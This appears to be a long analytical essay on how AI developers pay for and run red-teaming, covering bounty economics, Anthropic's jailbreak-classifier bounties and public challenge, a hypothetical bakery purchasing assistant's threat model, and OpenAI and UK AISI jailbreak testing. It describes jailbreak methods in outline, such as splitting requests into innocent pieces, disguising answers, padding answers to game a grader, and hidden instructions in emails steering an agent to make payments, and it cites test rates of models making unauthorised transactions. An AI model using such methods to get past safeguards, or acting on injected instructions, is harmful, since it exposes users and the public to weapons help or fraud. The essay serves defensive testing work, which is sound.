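OpenAI has paid for other kinds of testing along with its bounties. When it raised the top reward in 2025, it hired SpecterOps, a security firm, to simulate attacks on its systems continuously, as Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. It made a similar arrangement with Cathedral Systems as part of the November 2026 announcement, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

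Any realistic bounty leaves some threats unexamined. If checking a threat takes 40 hours and has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the reward would have to be $400,000 to match $100 an hour. A contract buys the same 40 hours for $4,000. The bounty's expected cost to the developer is also $4,000 (1% of $400,000), but few companies would post such a reward and few testers would accept a 99% chance of earning nothing.

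Bounties also give testers little reason to do dull work, such as repeating last year's attacks after every update. The attacks will probably all fail, and a bounty tester earns nothing for confirming that, even though it is what the developer hopes to learn.

The weakness of paying for time is that the tester gets her $4,000 whatever she finds. She might run a standard list of attacks and log the failures properly without trying anything original. If she notices something strange on the last afternoon, following it up means unpaid work. The hope of being hired again may motivate her, but it can also make her reluctant to embarrass the client.

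Payment also affects who applies. Given a choice between $10,000 for 100 hours of work and a shot at the $50,000 prize, people who think they have more than a 20% chance of winning should prefer the prize, if they can bear the risk. The fee will appeal more to people who doubt themselves. A developer that pays by time therefore has to judge applicants' skill before hiring, while one that pays by result can leave that judgment to the applicants.

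### Combining a fee with a bonus

A mixed contract splits the risk. The developer could pay $60 an hour for 100 hours and add $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. A tester with a 20% chance of finding one expects to earn $100 an hour in total, the same as under the plain contract. A tester with a 2% chance expects $64 and one with a 40% chance expects $140, so the offer still rewards skill but pays every tester something. Seven of the testers whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed wanted pay to reflect effort as well as results, as this contract would.

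Sridhar and Ng describe a similar arrangement at Google, which paid established testers a high retainer for regular work, plus performance bonuses. They quote a leading tester, Jack Cable, who found this attractive, but worry that such deals could draw the best people away from poorer companies. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, replied that testers need two or three years to build a reputation, which leaves smaller programmes with plenty of rising talent.

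A company can also draw testers away from its own bounty. In December 2024 Google offered a large grant to a small group of its top testers, and Wang and colleagues say this pulled the testers' attention from the regular programme. A developer that hires the best testers from its bounty should expect fewer good reports from the bounty for a while, and the drop would not be evidence that its product has improved.

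The bonus can also distort the paid work. If the bakery pays an expert to check twelve threats and promises $2,000 for hijacking the purchasing assistant, she will be tempted to spend most of the week on the assistant. The bakery could pay the bonus only if she properly records her work on the other eleven threats, or it could offer a smaller bonus for a serious finding under any of the twelve.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) analyses another way to reduce the tester's risk. The developer plants bugs, sets how hard they are to find and offers prizes for them, which gives people a reason to take part even if there may be no real bugs. The bakery could hide an invented recipe behind a weakness it already understands and offer $200 to whoever finds it. If nobody does, the bakery also learns that the lack of other reports is only weak evidence that there are no real bugs. The planted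 weakness has to resemble the real ones, or testers will just become good at finding planted bugs.

### What may not carry over to models

The expected-pay calculation works for jailbreaks as well as software bugs. The elasticities are much less reliable for jailbreaks, because both studies counted software security flaws, which engineers can usually fix one at a time. A developer that tripled its jailbreak reward might only get more rewordings of the same trick.

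A count of findings can also be the wrong measure. A developer offering a prize for a universal jailbreak mostly wants to know whether anyone can find one, and may learn far less from the second success than from the first. It then needs to know how much a higher prize raises the chance of at least one success, and it can't learn that from a study of monthly bug counts.

The supply of skilled testers may also differ. The response Google saw depended on professionals who already knew how to find serious bugs and were spending their time elsewhere. It's unclear how many such people exist for a new kind of model flaw. If there are only a few, a higher reward may have little effect until others learn the skill.

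Rewards are harder to compare because testers can sell their findings to other buyers. Wang and colleagues note that brokers of software exploits pay far more than bounties do, though only for select bugs, and Sridhar and Ng think criminal demand may explain why financial companies receive fewer reports. A broker might pay less for a jailbreak than for a software exploit because the developer can block it overnight, but someone who needs it to work only once might pay a great deal.

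A developer can still learn something about its own testers by changing only the reward for a few months. OpenAI doubled the reward in its biology bounty within three weeks of retiring one of the models, so a change in the number of successes could be due to the larger reward or the change in models. Keeping the model, the questions and the rules fixed would have little downside unless the safeguards urgently need repair.

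## Anthropic's bounty on its jailbreak classifiers, worked through

Anthropic has let several groups of outside testers attack successive versions of a safeguard it calls constitutional classifiers, and has published how it ran the tests and what they found. Its staff write rules about which content is allowed (recipes for mustard, in Anthropic's example) and which isn't (recipes for mustard gas). A language model uses the rules to generate many example questions and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those. In the original design, one classifier read the user's input, and another read the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

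### The 2024 programme

Anthropic's first bounty on these classifiers tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Anthropic used Claude 3 Opus to score the applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and sent nearly all the invitations to high scorers. The invitees included university professors, full-time bounty hunters and newcomers.

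Only about 183 of the testers became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three. Testers were given a description of how the system worked and had two months to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the tester's method got the model to answer. An all-or-nothing prize would have given testers no reason to report a method that worked on seven questions, and Anthropic would have learned much less.

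Grading had to be quick and consistent, so Anthropic automated most of it. For each question, it collected answers from a model without safeguards and had a language model list the key details in them. A grading model then counted how many of those details appeared in a tester's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without safeguards. On one question, the list had 12 details and that model averaged 9.2, so a tester's answer needed at least five to pass.

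The bakery could grade leaked rye recipes the same way. It would ask an unfiltered copy of its chatbot for the recipe several times, list the details that usually came up, such as flour weights and oven temperature, and count how many of them each leak contained.

HackerOne's reviewers ran the grader and told testers which answers had passed, but not their scores, and testers could resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues consider this generous, because a real attacker without scientific training couldn't tell which answers were good. A real attacker could try more than twice, but would have to guess whether each attempt had worked.

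Testers had to supply their message IDs to guard against invented results. If at least two answers passed, Anthropic retrieved the actual exchange and graded it again.

### What $95,000 bought

The testers submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28, mostly because they were inapplicable or attacked the wrong subject, and analysed the other 85. At half detail, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten, so nobody had found a universal jailbreak. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful tester answered six across all their reports.

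The questions varied greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest. A universal jailbreak had to answer all ten, so the hardest questions largely decided the result, and an easier set might have produced a winner. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

They also estimate what partial success would be worth to someone making a weapon. In the simplest version of this argument, the work takes ten steps that each need a detailed answer, and the attacker, like the best tester, gets such an answer 60% of the time. The chance of getting all ten is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Their own model allows for partial answers, and it also suggests that the classifiers could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude if the process is long. The model assumes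 that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who could fill the gaps from a textbook would do much better.

Anthropic estimated the testers' hours from its logs. It divided time into equal blocks, counted a tester as working in any block with at least one query, and chose the block length so that the totals matched what 69 testers had reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the company's announcements is the low end of that range. Respondents may have overstated their hours, although Anthropic paid them the same $50 whatever they answered.

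Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for the surveys. That comes to about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the interval, which is very cheap for skilled security work. But the figure covers only rewards, not HackerOne's fees, the computing the testers used, or the staff who screened applicants, wrote the grading system and investigated reports. It is also a poor guide to what any one tester earned. There were only 113 reports from 183 active testers, so at least 70 testers filed none and would have earned nothing beyond a survey payment.

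The prototype was also far too strict to release. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and a system that refuses that much will also leak less harmful information. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. That version performed well in automated tests, but the 2024 testers had never attacked it, so their failure is evidence only about the prototype.

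### High scores for harmless answers

Anthropic's researchers read the highest-scoring reports and found that most had exploited the grading rule without really defeating the classifiers. Some testers had reworded the question until it asked about something broader and harmless. Others had got the model to write very long answers, which tended to include many of the listed details simply because of their length.

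Suppose a tester asks the bakery's chatbot for a long technical guide to baking bread. The reply mentions flour, salt, yeast, kneading time and oven temperature, so it matches five of the 12 details on the rye list. It passes even though the tester still can't bake the bakery's rye loaf.

The rules paid for matching details, so this wasn't cheating, but it did affect what the testers produced. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% got a passing answer, they think because the testers had changed the questions so much. With both classifiers on, the figure was 0.5%, so the classifiers stopped about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (1 − 0.5/16 ≈ 0.97). A developer that credited its safeguard with stopping every failed prompt would be including many that fail without it.

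The effect on the main result is harder to judge. A lenient grader makes it more impressive that nobody passed all ten questions. But testers who could collect partial rewards for vague answers had less reason to spend weeks on a real bypass, and nobody had a reason to seek more than half the detail. Sharma and colleagues concede that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

In later automated tests, Anthropic required a model to confirm that each answer addressed the original harmful question. A developer could also have an expert read every report that would earn a large reward. That would have been manageable here, since only nine reports covered more than six questions.

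One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found a fault in the software around the classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but the system still sent the user up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic didn't count this as a defeat of the classifiers, which is fair if the aim was to measure the classifiers, but the extra text would be just as useful to someone trying to build a weapon, whichever component had failed. Other developers should decide before they start whether such a finding earns the full reward, because testers can only attack the whole system and can't tell which part let them through.

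### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. The demonstration had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count seems to exclude anyone who tried that question and failed.

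The challenge began without prizes. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The money may have drawn better testers or persuaded people to persist, but a difficult attack also takes several days to build, so the timing doesn't show whether the prizes or the extra time mattered.

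A team of two won the $20,000 for what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another winner's method was borderline because it needed changes for some questions and required the tester to feed in parts of one answer. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid all four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 it hadn't promised. This was generous, and probably sensible for a company that wanted the same people to come back. The rewards came to about $15 an hour.

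Participants used an automatic grader, which sometimes made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, perhaps because a model trained to avoid weapons information was reading a lot of it. Most people ran the grader again. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun, and it regraded two people who had passed seven levels and failed the eighth. Because $20,000 went to the first person to finish, even a rare grading error could change who won.

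Anthropic points out that the grader also made the attack easier than it would be in real life, where testing an answer about chemical weapons means trying to follow it. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those people found.

### Why zero and one are compatible

The results don't show that testers in the open crowd were more likely to succeed than the vetted testers. None of the 183 vetted testers succeeded, which by the rule of three is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.6% per tester. One of the 339 testers in the open crowd succeeded, a rate of about 0.3%, which is well inside that range. If the true rate had been 0.3% in both tests, there would have been a 58% chance that none of the vetted testers succeeded.

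Counting hours leads to a similar conclusion. At a rate of one success per 3,700 hours, the 2024 testers would have had about a 28% chance of finding nothing in 4,720 hours.

A larger difference in results would still have been hard to interpret, because Anthropic changed much more than the pool.

| | 2024 programme | February 2025 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | 405 invited testers, nearly all from 800 applicants | Anyone |
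| Testers counted | 183 active | 339 who passed the first question |
| Time allowed | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Target | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Passes and failures, then one retry | An automatic grader that testers could rerun |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report, by number of questions | Prizes for the first to finish, announced on day three |
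| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Several of these changes favoured the public. A method had to cover fewer questions, all in one field, and the automatic grader let people see at once whether a small adjustment had helped. If the demonstration used classifiers closer to the later, less strict version, that would have helped too. But the vetted testers had more time and worked longer, about 26 hours each compared with 11 for the public. To compare the pools fairly, Anthropic would have had to give both the same system, questions, grader and rewards, and it would still have needed far more than one success to show a difference between them.

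### Later classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic started a second bounty programme to test classifiers it hadn't yet released. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the programme began with testers from the earlier one, who already had some experience with the task.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four systems. The oldest had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, like the 2024 prototype. Testers had learned to get past it by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that the output looked harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange" classifier, which evaluated the answer together with the question. This took about 50% more compute to run, so the next system screened every exchange with a lightweight classifier and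 passed only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, a simple detector did the first screening using the guarded model's internal activity, which took almost no extra compute because the model had already produced that activity.

Testers tried to get the model to answer eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with half the full detail.

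| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | Four at half detail |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | One at half detail |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None at full detail |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None at half detail |

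The four successes against the oldest system met the standard that nobody had met in 2024, and took an average of 27 hours of work by the testers' own account. Anthropic mentions only one universal jailbreak in its January 2026 summary of how the first generation had fared. That count matches the result of the public challenge but leaves out these four. They extracted less detail than an unguarded model would give, but still passed the half-detail test.

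The final system did best, with testers finding one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. It also refused only 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial on real conversations, so this time the testers were attacking a system the company could deploy.

One finding is too few to show that the final system is safer than the others. At the two-stage classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, and testers would make one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would make one or none about 12% of the time. There is better evidence that the three newer systems, taken together, are safer than the oldest. They had eight findings in 993,000 attempts, while the oldest had 13 in 695,000. If all the systems were equally easy to beat, the oldest would do that badly only about 4% of the time. These calculations treat every attempt as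 independent, which is too optimistic, because one tester with one good trick could have produced several of the 13 findings.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but a determined attacker still might. The chance of finding one is probably below 0.17% per hour, yet at that rate someone who worked for 200 hours would have a 29% chance of success. Attackers may well work that long, since the tester who beat the exchange classifier on all eight questions needed 100 hours. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

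### How Anthropic changed the rules

Before testing the two-stage classifier, Anthropic revised the bounty in ways that addressed several weaknesses of the 2024 version. It raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only a few questions. It also began multiplying the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. This gave testers some reason to keep improving an answer after it reached 50%, although 5% is a small bonus for increasing an answer's detail by half.

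Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, along with the lists used to grade them. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and grading lists improved testers' reports. Retired questions are a good choice for this because a tester who sees the live list can aim for its details without really answering the question. An old list shows testers only what kind of answer the developer wants.

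Anthropic also changed what it gave testers, because some had joined for the free computing. It replaced credits that could be spent on any use of Claude with access to a special copy of the guarded model. In its analysis, it excluded anyone whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since they might not have been attacking anything. Including them would have counted ordinary use as attempted attacks and made every system look safer.

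These revisions make the four systems harder to compare. Testers of the two newer systems had better instructions and a higher top reward, which should have produced more findings, but half of the questions were new and may have been harder. Cunningham and colleagues also counted the 1,736 hours in five-minute blocks, so that figure may not be directly comparable with the 4,720 hours from 2024, and neither method counts time testers spend thinking away from the computer.

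They add that software faults created effective jailbreaks again during development. Because the 128-token error was not an isolated case, developers should test the complete system each time they change how the classifiers connect to it.

### The current programme

The programme is now permanent. Under the terms Anthropic published on 16 March 2026, it pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, more than twice the 2024 maximum. Anthropic reviews applications continuously and still requires a non-disclosure agreement.

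The scope is narrower than in 2024. Anthropic pays only for methods that extract detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats, so a method that works only on chemical weapons would presumably earn nothing. Anthropic sets the reward at its own discretion, on a sliding scale of detail and accuracy, so testers can't calculate in advance how much a partial success will earn. They roughly could when payment depended on the number of questions answered.

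Anthropic also uses the testers to check whether its monitoring detects attacks. This is useful because a successful jailbreak is less dangerous if it is detected. The check would be more useful if the company published how many successful attacks its monitoring had missed.

### Narrow jailbreaks and a different way of grading

A bounty on universal jailbreaks doesn't cover methods that unlock only one kind of behaviour, and one of these led to the suspension of an Anthropic model in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June the US government, which had learned of their report, restricted foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

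Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in saying so, but it named the models it tested, so others can check the claim. It also trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic then opened a separate programme on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and introduced a draft severity scale from 0 to 4 with it. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero overall. Reviewers can raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but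 they can't lower it.

Log4Shell, for example, is a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that discovered it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored highly, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Security researcher Chema Alonso welcomes the scale in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), because many papers measure jailbreaks only against standard lists of blocked prompts. The scale should also be harder to game than a count of matching details, because a long, vague answer gives an attacker nothing new and so scores nothing, however many technical terms it contains. But reviewers need to know what attackers can already do, which changes whenever someone releases a better tool, so a tester's report could lose its value while it waits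 for review.

The scale would be a poor basis for setting rewards, though. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score for ease of obtaining it, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. This suits the scale's proposed purpose, which is to guide how quickly Anthropic responds, since thousands of people may already be using the public jailbreak. But if Anthropic also set rewards this way, it would pay testers extra for jailbreaks they could copy from a forum.

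## Running a contracted red-team engagement

A developer running a bounty writes the rules and waits for reports, but one running a contracted engagement has to decide beforehand what the testers will examine and keep making decisions until they have retested the repairs. Suppose the bakery plans to give its purchasing assistant access to the shop's email and bank account so that it can read and pay invoices. Before granting this access, the bakery hires a testing firm to attack a copy of the assistant.

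### The threat model

The bakery would do better to list the losses it fears than the attacks it has heard of. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give this advice in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They belong to Microsoft's in-house red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. For each threat, they describe the system, the person using or attacking it, the methods, the weakness that lets the methods work, and the damage. They choose the damage first, then work backwards through the ways someone could cause it.

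For the bakery, the worst damage is probably money going to the wrong place, and at least four people could cause that.

| Who | What they can do | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Email the shop | Hidden text in the email makes the assistant pay the stranger |
| A dishonest supplier | Send invoices that the assistant expects | The assistant pays for flour that never arrived |
| An employee | Give the assistant instructions | The assistant pays the employee's rent |
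| The owner | Give the assistant vague instructions | The assistant pays the same bill twice |

The last entry is easy to leave out because it involves no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues test for accidents as well as attacks, and they think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by mistake.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and safeguards, includes tests of this kind of mistake. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had an unauthorised-transaction rate of 38.0%, which fell to 7.4% when it had a policy telling it when to ask the user first. Astra's rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it. Everyday rates are probably lower because OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, but these mistakes can happen without an attacker,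 and a shop that pays 100 invoices a month can't ignore them.

A threat model whose entries all describe clever tricks and never mention a sum of money probably lists familiar attacks instead of likely losses. Outside specialists can help with the threat model too. OpenAI brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days, partly to work out which steps towards a biological weapon a future model might make easier.

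### The test plan

The plan sets out how the testers will examine each threat, which version of the assistant they will attack and what counts as success. A common mistake is to test only the language model. Most people whom CSET met at DEF CON took "red teaming" to mean prompting. A firm that does the same could spend two weeks sending the assistant deceptive emails and never notice that the shop's payment software accepts orders from anyone who knows its web address. A report made up entirely of conversations with the model is a warning sign of this mistake.

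Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue for testing the whole product. In an AI service that processed video, they found an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal resources with a malicious file. This kind of flaw is well known, and more safety training for the AI model would not have removed it. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often work as well as ones that need a mathematical analysis of the model, so the bakery's testers should probably try the simple ones first.

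A small model that can't decode a disguised instruction can't obey it either, so Bullwinkel and colleagues would leave out that test. If the bakery later switches to a more capable model, it will have to add the test back.

Software can take over the repetitive work. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free red-teaming tool, can vary an attack, run it many times and score simple results, which lets testers try more attack routes and estimate how often each one succeeds. CSET points out that such tools handle only certain kinds of input and can't settle what counts as a failure. A script that sends the assistant 10,000 emails won't reveal that anyone on the shop's guest wifi can edit the list of suppliers.

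The wording of testers' instructions can also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. They then ran an experiment, rewriting the instructions from each of five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI model playing the attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

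The vaguest and the most specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that included examples also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse. The attackers in this experiment were all AI models, though, whereas a human expert can ignore a confusing brief or phone the client. The bakery still needs its definitions for grading, so it shouldn't drop them on this evidence. At little extra cost, it could give half the testers a broad brief, such as making the assistant lose the shop money, and the other half a narrow one, such as getting it to pay an account that isn't on the supplier list.

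### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement set out what the testers may touch and when they must stop. The bakery might give them a simulated bank and invented suppliers, forbid them to email real suppliers, and name someone who can shut the assistant down at any hour. The rules should also cover what happens if a tester comes across a real customer's details.

The test copy might still hold a working password for the real bank account, and the first sign might be the miller reporting a duplicate payment. Before testing starts, the bakery can check by telling the copy to send one cent to the owner's real account and confirming that nothing arrives.

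Rules can also be too strict. If the bakery forbids forged invoices because they seem dishonest, the testers can't check what a dishonest supplier could do. This problem is easy to miss unless the firm has to explain why it left a threat untested.

### Experts, access and time

Testing the assistant requires people who understand prompt injection, others who can break ordinary software, and someone who knows how invoice fraud works. A retired bookkeeper may be more useful for the fraud work than another hacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI models can grade simple outputs, such as hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where their team has turned to human experts.

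The red team should also attack the assistant in the languages it will encounter, including Frisian if the bakery buys rye from a mill that writes in it. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stage of training. It's less clear how well they carry over to languages with little written text.

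A testing firm may present its best people in the proposal but send juniors to do the work. The client can prevent this by naming the testers in the contract, and can check the log to see who did the testing.

The bakery must then decide how much the testers can see. A tester with ordinary access sees only how the assistant behaves. In grey-box testing, the developer also shares some inside information, such as which filter blocked an email and why. This can save testers from spending their first three days guessing how the filters work and filling the log with small probes that lead nowhere. But it may also lead them to build an attack that no outsider could have designed, so they should mark every finding that relied on inside information and try to reproduce it without that information.

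Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks in the exercises that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed. Suppose a certain attack takes an expert six hours to find on average, and the expert is equally likely to find it at any moment. The expert would have a 28% chance of finding it in two hours (1 − e^(−2/6) ≈ 0.28) and a 98% chance in 24 hours.

Developers often set the end date of a red-team engagement by counting back from the launch. They can check whether they allowed enough time by looking at when the findings arrived. If the testers made two serious findings on each of the last three days, more probably remain, and the developer should extend the contract.

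### Logging and grading

The log should record every attempt, including failures, along with the tester's name, the time, and the assistant's version and settings. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the full sequence of steps in an attack so it can reproduce the finding. If the testers got the assistant to make three payments, the bakery needs to know whether they sent 10 emails or 2,000. Even a low success rate, though, could be profitable for a scammer who sends thousands.

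OpenAI's results for Astra show how much the choice of measure and attacks can matter. In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted instructions hidden in outside content 99.79% of the time. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its contests and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success implied by OpenAI's tests, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, but Gray Swan's attacks seem to have been harder to resist than OpenAI's.

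The bakery should define its severity grades in the plan, before testing starts. It might call a finding critical if a stranger could use it to take money, and serious if only an insider could. If it waits until the findings are in, it will be tempted to grade a stranger's theft of $40 as minor to avoid delaying Friday's launch. With the definitions already in the plan, anyone can compare them with the grades in the report and see whether a finding was downgraded.

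OpenAI grades jailbreaks of Astra in two steps. It first measures how much forbidden behaviour the jailbreak unlocks, then checks how well the jailbroken model still works. The second step is sensible because some jailbreaks make a model less capable, and a hacker gains little from a model that complies but can no longer write working code.

### The report, the repairs and the retest

A useful report covers the threats the testers didn't examine as well as those they did. It should give the hours spent on each threat, the testers' access and the exact version they attacked. Feffer, Qian and colleagues would also include the testers' instructions, because they think nobody can interpret the results without them. The bakery should keep the firm's first draft. If the final summary is much less alarming than the draft, or a threat from the plan is missing, someone should explain why.

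Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They offered a bank of questions for planning an exercise. Questions like these can also help recipients of a finished report judge how much work went into it.

At Microsoft, the red team finds risks and the product teams fix them. This lets testers look for problems without worrying about how difficult they will be to fix, but each finding then needs a named person responsible for dealing with it. Otherwise, the client may discover a year later that its staff read the report but didn't fix the problems.

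Suppose the bakery tries to repair the flaw by making the assistant ask the owner before it pays a new account. The same testers should repeat their old attacks, try variations on them, and then send a month's worth of ordinary invoices. If the assistant now asks for approval 60 times a day, the owner will soon approve everything without reading it, and the repair will achieve very little.

Safeguards that make a model refuse more harmful requests often make it refuse more harmless ones too. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3% compared with 99%. A retest that measured only the attacks would not have shown this drop in harmless requests answered.

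Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can create new weaknesses. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 models. They also think developers should assume that a model that reads untrusted text could produce any output. The bakery could therefore set a daily limit of $300 at the bank, where the assistant can't change it. A scammer might still fool the assistant, but it would take a lot of work to get $300.

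### OpenAI's outside testers, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as reporting that over 400 external testers and experts spent more than 9,000 hours testing GPT-5, which the company released in August 2025. That averages about 22 hours each, or roughly three working days, although some people probably did far more than others. Their priorities included violent attack planning, reliable jailbreaks and prompt injections.

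An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that testing took about 5,000 hours, apparently counting internal and external work together. The two numbers may cover different parts of the work, but a reader can't tell which to use. SC Media also reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5, so jailbreaks evidently remained after thousands of hours of testing. A total also doesn't show how much time went into any one threat.

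OpenAI described the procedure most fully for GPT-5.6, in July 2026. Four private red-teaming organisations that had worked with OpenAI on earlier models started on 3 June and tested the model for more than a month. They combined human experts with automated attacks, and their main task was to find universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity and biology.

The testers attacked through a special connection that behaved like the product but also let them read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for dangerous content and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each exchange. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak worked on several examples, then ran longer tests to see whether it allowed extended hacking work. It reports that it mitigated all the four organisations' findings before launch, but it does not give the number of findings, people or hours.

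UK AISI tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards separately, with similar access and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

| Model and testers | What they found | What followed |
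|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI | A universal cybersecurity jailbreak, after six hours of expert work | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| GPT-5.5, expert campaigns | Jailbreaks on biology and cybersecurity | The launch version blocked all the verified high-severity ones |
| GPT-5.6, four private organisations | An unpublished number of findings | OpenAI mitigated all of them before launch |
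| GPT-5.6, UK AISI | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to block them, and UK AISI expected more |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria | Testing continued after launch |

A developer can truthfully announce that it has dealt with every finding even if its testers expect to break the system again next week. The announcement covers known attacks, but customers are more interested in unknown ones. To estimate the risk from those, customers would need to know how long testers took to find each new jailbreak.

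OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI's jailbreak, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the changes worked because the version it received for the retest had a configuration problem. A developer can avoid this by trying the retest version a few days before handing it over, using an attack it knows the safeguards should block. It should also leave enough time before launch to supply another version.

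The biology campaign for GPT-5.5 is a good argument for testing the whole system. Persistent experts got the model to fail, but a separate classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI would have overestimated the danger if it had tested the model alone, and it might not have learned how much depended on the classifier from testing only the finished product.

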